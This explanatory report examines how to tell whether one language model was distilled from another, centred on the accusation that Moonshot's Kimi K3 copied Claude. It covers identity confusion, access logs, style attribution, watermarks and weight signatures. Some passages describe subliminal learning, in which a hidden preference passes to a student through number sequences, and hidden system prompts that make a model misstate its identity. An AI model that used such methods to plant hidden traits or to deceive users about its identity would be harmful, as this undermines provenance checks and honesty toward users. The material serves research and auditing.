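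A model can learn that name through distillation. Some of Claude's answers mention Claude or Anthropic, and a student trained on them becomes more likely to repeat the names. A handful of examples might be enough, since Fortier and colleagues needed only five to seven copies of one example to teach a model a new image for time. But a developer can easily search the answers for a rival's name and delete every match, which would leave the rest of the teacher's influence in place.

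Contamination can have the same effect, because the web contains many pasted conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Even a model that was never trained on ChatGPT's answers can complete "I am" with "ChatGPT" if most of the text about AI assistants in its training data concerns ChatGPT.

A hidden system prompt can make almost any model give almost any name, so a reseller could present a cheap model as Claude, or Claude as something else. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that the Chinese company MiniMax inserted instructions to make Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, identify itself as a MiniMax product. If Claude had then given MiniMax's name, that would not have been evidence that Anthropic had copied MiniMax.

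These causes, along with inherited weights, should leave somewhat different patterns:

| Cause | Pattern to look for | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's name appears after fine-tuning | Ask the base model the same question |
| Contamination | The base model already gives the name | Search the pretraining data |
| Plausible guess | The name changes with the language or wording | Ask in several languages |
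| Hidden system prompt | The name appears through only one service | Run the weights without a system prompt |
| Inherited weights | The model names the maker of its base | Compare the weights |

The patterns overlap. For example, a fine-tuning set may contain web text, so a name that first appears after fine-tuning could still come from contamination. Most of the checks also require the model's weights or its developer's help.

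### How common the mistake is

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They tested 27 models and found what they call identity confusion in seven (25.93%). At the time, when a model gave another model's name, people usually suspected that its company had relabelled someone else's model. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, had appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and had sent a user to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek denied the allegation and blamed widely used training data.

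To test for relabelling, the researchers compared the outputs of confused models with those of other models. The outputs differed clearly, so the researchers concluded that the confused models were hallucinating, meaning that they made false statements that did not result from copying. The difference in outputs is good evidence against relabelling but poor evidence against distillation, because a student built on different weights can learn a name and many other habits from a teacher and still have a different overall pattern of outputs.

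The researchers also list cases that don't fit the usual accusation of copying. When users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, the Chinese company Baidu's assistant. Google's earlier assistant, Bard, agreed that Baidu had developed it and stuck to this when the user switched to English. The user had suggested Baidu in the question, which makes Bard's answer weaker evidence. Few people would infer from either case that Google had distilled Baidu's model. Chinese web text is a likelier explanation, and it would explain equally well why a Chinese model claims to be ChatGPT. GPT-4 has also called itself GPT-3, presumably because so much of its training text predated it.

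Lee and colleagues, whose similarity scores barely distinguished R1 from another company's reasoning model, also ran an identity test. They started with 50 prompts designed to get past a model's training about its own name. A program kept the prompts that worked and rewrote them to find better ones. The "strict" score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25%, which the researchers treated as a possible sign of distillation. It scored only 7% on their "hard" measure, which excludes prompts containing identity-related words. Many of the original prompts had probably suggested the wrong answer.

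Their comparison of base models with instruction-tuned versions is more informative:

| Model | Strict score, base version | Strict score, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues interpret this as more distillation in the base models. But developers usually distil from text during fine-tuning, and base models haven't been fine-tuned. A simpler explanation is that the base models learned other assistants' names from the web, or guessed, and that instruction tuning then taught them their own. Meta's larger Llama base model even scored higher than DeepSeek-V3. A low score doesn't rule out distillation either, because training on a few examples of the right name could stop a student model from giving the wrong one as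 easily as it could an independent model.

More than a year after the Spartacus study, *Just Ask* (2026) found a similar rate in a different set of models. Of 41 models, 11 (26.8%) misidentified their developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. The 11 included models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States and Mistral in France, so the mistake is not limited to Chinese companies' models.

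At least two of the 11 models probably inherited weights from the developer they named, so their wrong answers are still correct clues to their lineage. UI-TARS, which TikTok's owner ByteDance built on Alibaba's Qwen models, named Alibaba Cloud as its developer. A model from the German company TNG, which is known for merging DeepSeek's published weights, named DeepSeek as its developer.

The four models that named Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how strongly such an answer suggests distillation from Claude. Suppose that none of them had learned from Claude, so that about 10% of unrelated models name Anthropic. If every model distilled from Claude also did so, the likelihood ratio would be about 10, and the answer would raise a 5% prior probability of distillation to 35%. If only half did, the probability would rise to 21%. Nobody outside the companies that made the four models knows whether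 any of them trained on Claude's answers. If some did, the rate among unrelated models would be lower and the evidence would be stronger.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked the question less directly, hiding it in stories, puzzles and pictures and telling the model to work out the answer. If the model avoided answering, another AI model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. They tested 16 models in 90 or 120 conversations each. The models gave a false identity in the first person in 0% to 82% of their conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate. Telling a model to deduce an answer encourages guessing, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see.

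Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a false identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor, K2.6, did so in 11%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 74% to 14% between versions. Krishna and Jain suggest that the companies may have trained the newer models more heavily on their own identity, but this is unconfirmed. Because the rate can change this much between neighbouring versions, it is a poor measure of how much a company has distilled.

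Grok-4.1-fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored close to zero. Yet according to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony may concern other versions of Grok, but it shows that a company can distil a rival's models and still sell a model that gets its own name right.

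### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that the US government would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones and could impose sanctions if they were. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the trade researcher Zhou Mi as replying that such remarks reflected American anxiety about China's progress (*US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, 2026). Bessent also claimed that US "watermarks", statistical marks deliberately placed in a model's outputs, had been found in Chinese models.

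On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. He gave no public evidence, and Moonshot denied the accusation. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February, but Fable 5 did not come out until June, so Defense One (2026) cannot be quite right in reporting that Anthropic made the same accusations in February.

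China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology summarises the statement as a flat rejection of the charge and an argument that distillation is widespread in both countries. Musk's testimony supports the point about American companies. But Moonshot may still have used distillation in this case even if the practice is common, so only the denial answers the accusation against it.

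The dates limit what Moonshot could have done with Fable 5. FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended* gives the model's launch date as 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and early on 13 June (GMT) Anthropic suspended the model. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive*, quotes the company's explanation that it had to disable the model for all customers to be sure of complying. A foreign company therefore could not have got around the order by posing as an American customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that access resumed on 1 July.

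Fable 5 was therefore available for about 18 days before K3's release: less than four in June and 15 in July. This practically rules out a large role in K3's pretraining, which takes far longer, but it does not rule out fine-tuning. If Moonshot stopped collecting answers a week before the release, it would have had about 11 days. Gathering 800,000 answers in that time, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for its small students, would have required about 73,000 a day. Spread over 500 accounts, that is about 145 answers per account per day, which is easily feasible.

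Even a small round of fine-tuning late in training could also change K3's style a great deal. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 200 answers from a second teacher was enough for their test to identify that teacher in every trial, although the students were small models. Fable 5 could therefore have made K3 sound like Claude while contributing little to its abilities, most of which Moonshot would have had to build before June.

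### Evidence from access records

Anthropic's logs are evidence that does not depend on how K3 behaves. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* summarises a report of 23 February in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article.

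Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million of the exchanges, made through hundreds of accounts, to Moonshot. It reports that these exchanges focused on coding, data analysis, controlling computers, vision, and reasoning by AI agents. If each exchange had supplied one training example, Moonshot would have had about four times as many examples as DeepSeek used for its small student models.

That is an upper limit, because the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI says that MiniMax also used Claude Code for ordinary software work, which would create traffic but not training data. The 16 million exchanges average only about 670 per account, and a programmer working with an AI agent could generate that many in a few days. Moonshot's average is much higher, at roughly 7,000 if it had 500 accounts. Anthropic's case depends less on these totals than on the metadata, from which it claims to have traced DeepSeek's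 accounts to individual researchers.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic has not published the logs. According to Lawfare, the proxy services, or "transfer stations", that pass Chinese users' requests to Claude also serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, and charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Traffic from such a service may include a laboratory's requests, but the volume of traffic alone does not show how many.

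Anthropic later extended its accusations to Alibaba and the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest against Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its misuse cases, which was a distillation case, involved Fable-class or Mythos-class models.

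The US government made its most detailed accusation in an advisory on 8 September. The agencies that issued it allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

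The quantities fit that description only loosely. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than a thousandth of such a model's training text. Carefully chosen answers can still teach a model a lot about reasoning and tool use, as DeepSeek's small distilled models show, but it is unlikely to have got most of its knowledge from such answers.

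Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. Later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of the entries, but DeepSeek could not have collected answers from a model before it was available. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run it without opening an account. These problems are a good reason not to treat every entry as an established fact, though they do not refute the central claim.

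A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

The advisory recommends better detection, more information sharing between companies, and subtly altered answers for suspected distillers. It does not impose penalties. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance professional who says that American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit might have forced both sides to produce their records.

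### What Kimi's answer could mean

Bessent returned to the subject in an interview that Axios published on 3 October. *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (观察者网, 2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that he claimed Kimi thinks it is Claude and called "industrial-scale distillation" a polite term for theft. *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫* (張, 2026), a longer account on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, adds that Bessent said Kimi sends data back to Anthropic, sometimes including Chinese military weapons plans. He described all this as public information.

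K3's weights cannot send data to Anthropic by themselves, so someone's software has to pass the requests on. Moonshot might have sent its users' questions to Claude and collected the answers for training. That would be distillation, and Anthropic could find evidence of it in its logs. Or a service that sold access to "Kimi" might have been forwarding the questions to Claude and returning Claude's replies. In that case the answer "I am Claude" would have been true and would not be evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

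Anyone with enough hardware can rule out forwarding by running K3's published weights on a machine with no internet connection and no system prompt. If the model still claims to be Claude, the claim comes from the weights. Asking it in several languages and recording how often it gives that name would help distinguish a learned identity from a guess. Bessent's reported remarks include no such counts. Krishna and Jain report figures for K2.5 and K2.6 but did not test K3.

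Contamination could explain even a high rate. By 2026 the web contained many conversations with Claude, including programming sessions that people had posted. Moonshot could have gathered some of them without querying Claude.

### Whether Kimi K3 writes like Claude

Style is harder to remove than a name, so it is a better test. Desai and colleagues collected 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from each of 34 models. They then asked five leading AI models to name the author of each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The best three were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All three named the right laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but they credited at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude.

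Like Sun and colleagues' classifier, the detectors could therefore tell competing companies' models apart. But they did far worse on the other eight laboratories, naming the right one for 12% to 35% of texts. Often they seem to have given a famous name because they could not identify the writer. K3 might cause this error too, because it came out after June 2026, when Fable 5.2's training data ends.

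The results for Moonshot's earlier models are mixed. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, so its results changed sharply with K3. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had already attributed 88% and 93% of K2's texts to Claude, so their results for K3 were not much of a change.

The detectors' reasons are more useful than their verdicts. They cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing for most of the open-weight models' texts that they wrongly credited to Claude, but many more for K3. All three noted the same dry wit, Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted dashes with spaces around them. They found these traits far less often in older Kimi models. A separate statistical comparison of style showed the same shift, even after the researchers removed the dense manner common to recent models. These results are fairly good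 evidence that K3 writes more like Claude than its predecessors did.

They don't show that Fable 5 was the cause. The detectors can seldom identify an exact version, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The likeness could have come from Claude Opus or Sonnet models, which had been available for much longer, or from Claude's text on the web. K3 could also have converged on the style because Moonshot's human graders prefer that kind of prose.

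Desai and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reports of distillation, but the reports would also have been consistent with several other patterns. The advisory accuses Moonshot of using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a resemblance to any of them could have been taken as support for the accusation. The results for MiniMax are harder to reconcile with the reports. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the advisory names Claude and Gemini as sources for its M2 model, yet the detectors attributed most texts by its later M3 model to GPT. Either MiniMax switched to a different source model, or a large collection of Claude's answers had little effect on M3's style.

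### From access to an effect on the model

Accusing a company of distillation means claiming that it had access to the teacher model, collected the teacher's answers, trained on them, and that this training changed its own model. The evidence against Moonshot is strong for some of these claims and weak for others.

| Evidence | Access | Collection | Use in training K3 | Effect on K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
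| Anthropic's February report | Direct, but unpublished | Direct, but unpublished | None, as it came five months before K3 | None |
| The US agencies' advisory | Agencies' word | Agencies' word | Agencies' word | None |
| Fable 5's release dates | Possible for about 18 days | Enough time for a fine-tuning set | Fine-tuning possible, pretraining very unlikely | Large effect on style possible |
| K3 giving Claude's name | None | None | Weak | Shows one habit, origin unknown |
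| K3's writing style | None | None | Moderate for Claude, weak for Fable 5 | Fairly good evidence of likeness |

The top two rows come from interested parties, and outsiders can check only the other three. No public evidence connects the two groups of rows, because the logs cover only collection and the model's behaviour does not show where its habits came from.

Anthropic could help close that gap. K3's weights are public, so an independent auditor could measure the probability K3 assigns to the answers Claude gave the suspected accounts. The auditor would compare this with the probability K3 assigns to answers that Claude gave other customers on similar subjects in the same weeks, and that never appeared on the web. Claude wrote both sets, so a general resemblance between K3 and Claude, whatever its cause, should raise both probabilities about equally. If K3 assigned a clearly higher probability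 to the suspected accounts' answers, the most likely explanation would be that Moonshot had trained on them.

Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because a large model may keep little trace of any single answer and Moonshot may have rewritten what it collected. The auditor would also have to see customers' private conversations. But the test would produce evidence that neither government has offered. Moonshot could respond to it by showing the same auditor its fine-tuning data.

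## Planted marks, odd habits and weights as evidence of copying

Kimi K3 could have arrived at Claude's style by convergence, so better evidence of copying would be a trait that training hardly ever produces without the teacher. Biologists use rare insertions of mobile DNA in a similar way. The trait might be an accidental quirk in the teacher's text, a secret pattern that the teacher's owner put in that text, or a match between the two models' weights.

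### Unusual characters in o1's answers

OpenAI's o1 and o3 write an unusual number of characters outside ASCII, an old set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits and basic punctuation. Unicode, the modern standard, has over 140,000, including mathematical symbols and the round bullet "•". Rawat and colleagues, who developed DistillDetect, also devised a test for this quirk in suspected students of o1.

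The auditor takes answers written by o1 and makes two versions of each. One keeps the original characters, and the other replaces every character outside ASCII with a code, so that "•" becomes "\u2022". The auditor then measures the average loss per token of the suspect and of a reference model on both versions. A lower loss means that a model finds the text more probable. The result is

Δ = (suspect's loss − reference model's loss, coded version) − (suspect's loss − reference model's loss, original version)

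The figures in this example are invented:

| Version | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 1.50 | 1.36 | −0.14 |
| Original | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Here Δ is −0.14 − (−0.20), or 0.06. The suspect model has improved on both versions but more on the original, so it has learned the characters themselves as well as the content.

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small student models on o1's answers to 1,000 questions and tested them on 100 others. The students' gaps were between 0.057 and 0.073. The researchers also tested nine models from Google and Meta that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3, and those models' gaps ranged from −0.073 to 0.037.

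Three of the nine, all Gemma 3 models from Google, had gaps significantly above zero. The largest gap was 0.037, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so an auditor who looked only at significance would have accused Google of copying OpenAI. Google may just have trained Gemma 3 on more text that contains such characters. The researchers therefore judge by the size of the gap, and they treat the test as a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

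Every student showed a larger gap than any control. But nine controls without a false positive are compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of 28%. The likelihood ratio could then be as low as 3.5, which would raise a 5% prior probability of distillation to 16%. The comparison is also uneven. Each student was compared with itself before a short round of fine-tuning, while each control was compared with an older model from the same family. The controls had therefore changed in many more ways.

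DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.94, about 13 times that of any student. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the old DeepSeek model used as R1's reference in the main test is an equally poor baseline here. The gap depends heavily on the reference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.83 against GPT-2 XL, but 0.32 against the smaller GPT-OSS model.

Some teachers also repeat particular phrases. In 200 answers to mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. The second phrase is less frequent but probably the better marker, because any chatbot might write the first. Rawat and colleagues give these rates only for the teachers, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

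### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a trait that no reader could find in its training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the steps of a version with cats:

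1. The researchers instruct the teacher to think about cats all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

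In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and several models as students. The table shows how often each student named cats.

| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (same model as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
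| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The 67.7% figure is an average over six runs, with a 95% interval from 49% to 86%. The preference did not pass to OLMo, or even to the other sizes of Qwen, which the same company made.

Blank and colleagues explain the difference through activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes to represent the text it reads. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also produces a liking for cats. A different model represents cats differently, so learning to imitate the numbers doesn't produce that liking.

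The researchers tested this explanation by changing the teacher's activations. Students hardly acquired the preference when the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, but they acquired it when the researchers added the shift without giving the instruction.

Subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

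W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a matrix of original weights, B and A are two much smaller matrices, r is their rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, and α controls the addition's strength. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither passed on when the researchers trained all the weights. The opening instructions also mattered. One student was trained with instructions that called it Qwen. It named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instructions, and in 20% when the instructions called it ChatGPT.

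Two other studies show that identical starting weights are not strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences, a hundred times as many as the experiments above. A student built on Meta's Llama named cats in a few percent of its answers after training, compared with none of 1,000 before. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named cats in 57–80% of its answers. Each result comes from a single run, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same difference.

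*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small Pythia models with different starting weights, even when they were also trained on their text in a different order. Transfer occurred in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot have the same starting weights because their layers differ in size. The study also found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights had not been initialised with different random seeds, so even a documented lineage can contain mistakes.

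Strong transfer through numbers suggests that two models are closely related, though shared pretraining may sometimes be enough to cause it. An auditor with the suspect's weights could fine-tune a copy of the suspect on numbers from its alleged parent and check whether a preference passes on. The auditor would first have to try the test on many known relatives and unrelated models. Asking a suspect about its favourite animal would be uninformative, since Qwen2.5-1.5B named cats in 17.7% of its answers before any training on the numbers.

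Most accusations of distillation concern a student and teacher with different weights. Between such models, a preference hidden in numbers passes on weakly or not at all, so its absence from the student is poor evidence that nobody copied the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work suggesting that ordinary language carries hidden influence between model families better than numbers do.

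### Secret watermarks

The owner of a model can plant a mark in its output instead of waiting for a useful quirk to appear. In a watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the owner's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before each new token. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. The list changes at every step, so the pattern is hard to see without the key. The owner can use the key to count the green tokens in a text.

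If green tokens make up half of the vocabulary, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens and watermarked text noticeably more. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text acquires a weaker version of the same bias toward green tokens. They called such text "radioactive" because it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn this into a test for distillation. The auditor gives the suspect n pieces of text and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, then for any g above γ

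p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the suspect chooses green tokens 52% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, p is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. With 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.45, which is too high to be evidence of copying.

This p-value is stronger evidence of copying than the tiny ones from DistillDetect, because it rules out convergence. Two developers may train their models to write in the same style, but a random key determines the green tokens, so an independent model would favour them only by chance. The auditor can calculate an upper limit on the false-positive rate in advance, without testing a collection of unrelated models to see how often they share the mark.

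That limit holds only if the owner chose the key before looking at the suspect model. An owner who tried 1,000 keys and reported the best one could easily find a p-value near 0.001 by chance. Depositing the key with an independent party beforehand would prevent this. That party could also run the test, so the owner would not have to reveal the key to its rival.

The original watermark raises the scores of all green tokens by the same amount. Xu and colleagues instead use a small "proxy" model, which stands in for the unknown student, to work out which tokens would teach the preference most efficiently. They add to each token's score a multiple of

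Δₜ = qₜ × (1 − L) for a green token, and Δₜ = −qₜ × L for any other

where qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. In this invented example, L is 0.7:

| Token | Green? | Proxy's probability | Original watermark | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | yes | 0.6 | +1 | +0.18 |
| "thus" | no | 0.3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| "hence" | yes | 0.1 | +1 | +0.03 |

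The new method mainly changes the choice between "so" and "thus", which were both already likely. It barely raises the probability of "hence", although that token is also green. Forcing unlikely words into an answer makes the answer worse, and the derivation suggests that a student model would learn less of the preference from such words.

The researchers tested both watermarks on school mathematics problems, with one of DeepSeek's distilled models as the teacher. For each watermark they trained 100 students on marked answers, and they trained another 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the auditor could see only the student's chosen tokens, the student was a different model from the proxy, and the test did not use the student's training text. The new method identified 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the original watermark, and flagged no unmarked ones.

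Zero errors in 100 trials are compatible with a false-positive rate of 3%, so on this evidence alone the likelihood ratio could be as low as 18. That would still raise a 5% prior to about 50%, and an auditor can use the mathematical limit to set a stricter standard. A negative result is much weaker evidence. If the test misses 45% of students, a negative result lowers the 5% prior only to 2.3%.

The watermark also makes the teacher worse. At the strength used in this comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting and 40% at a much stronger one. No company would want to sell answers with that many added mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests, but a student could also train on unmarked answers, and in their experiments both methods became less effective as the share of marked answers fell.

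Rawat and colleagues note that later training can also weaken a mark, but a weak mark may still be detectable with the right test. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a watermark passed to a student model too faintly for the standard detector to find, but a test designed for that purpose detected it.

If the suspect model carries the mark, the owner's text probably influenced it, but that text may have reached it through contamination. To help distinguish copying from contamination, the owner could use a separate key for the accounts it suspects. If the suspect model then favoured the tokens selected by that key, web text from other customers would be an unlikely explanation.

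Scott Bessent claimed that investigators had found American watermarks in Chinese models. If they used a test of this kind, the result could be strong evidence of copying. To judge this, an outsider would need to know when the provider chose the key, how many models the investigators tested, and what p-values they obtained.

### What weights can show

When both models' weights are public, an auditor can look for inherited weights directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a measure for this called the centred residual signature. It starts from the way most language models process text, in a series of blocks that each add a correction to a running list of d numbers. In the part of the block the measure uses, one matrix of weights, W_in, converts the list to a different length, and another, W_out, converts it back. The signature is based on their product:

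M = W_out × W_in

M has d rows and d columns. The product is useful because it does not depend on the order in which a model stores its internal units, and that order has no effect on the model's answers.

Training tends to concentrate the product along its diagonal, the entries running from top left to bottom right. This happens in unrelated models as well, so it is a case of convergence within the weights. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal entries, tr(M)/d, from each of them:

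R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, if M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 5), its diagonal entries average 4, and R has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The researchers treat each R as a long list of numbers, match the blocks of the two models, and average the cosines between matching lists, so identical models score 1.

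In tests on small language models, the subtraction lowered the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. A measure that used only the strength of the diagonal had an accuracy of 0.42, which is worse than chance (0.5).

The researchers then compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with ten public models of the same size and design:

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
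| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuned from it | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | fine-tuned from it | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | long further training on code | 0.336 |
| Seven others | trained independently | close to 0 |

The paper's text puts the scores of all seven independent models below 0.00005, but its table gives 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA-7B. The discrepancy hardly matters, because both figures are about as small as chance would produce. With d at 4,096, two random lists of this kind would typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Even CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times 0.0004.

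Seven controls are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate by counting, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/8 under the rule that Chen and Du used for their shadow models. The stronger argument for a low rate is that separately trained weights have no known reason to match entry by entry across millions of positions. But the threshold depends on model size. In tests on very small networks, unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.20, so an auditor should not apply a single cut-off to every design.

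Vicuna's developers built it from a Meta model and trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Its score of 0.996 identifies the Meta model but not ChatGPT.

Thakur and Khoury tested distillation separately, using small models of about 30 million parameters:

| How the model was made | Average score against the original |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to save space | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.998 |
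| Fine-tuned normally | 0.980 |
| Between 30% and 70% of weights set to zero | 0.937 |
| Distilled into new weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The distilled students scored no higher than the independent models. The distillation had only a small effect on behaviour, since students chose the same next token as their teacher 79% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more often than independent models did. But stronger distillation probably would not change the result much, because a student that starts from new weights inherits none of its teacher's.

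The score therefore cannot settle an accusation of distillation, whether it is high or low. The measure also requires the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width, and it does not show which model came first. It would not help in the case of Kimi K3, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights and the accusation concerns Claude's answers.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, argue that distillation does pass on some internal habits. They study mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They compare which experts a model uses for different subjects and which it tends to use together. They trained pairs of students on nine sets of tasks, one student with help from DeepSeek-R1 and one without, then tested whether their method could identify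 the one that had learned from R1. It was 94% accurate with access to the students' routers and 100% accurate with access only to text.

Those results do not show that R1's internal habits reached the students, because the researchers could see only R1's text. They trained another mixture-of-experts model to imitate that text and used its routing in place of R1's. The comparison with R1 therefore depends on its text, as in other behavioural tests. One student in each pair was distilled, so the experiment does not measure false positives. With only nine pairs, a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%.

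### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, at the end of June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged weight inheritance rather than distillation.

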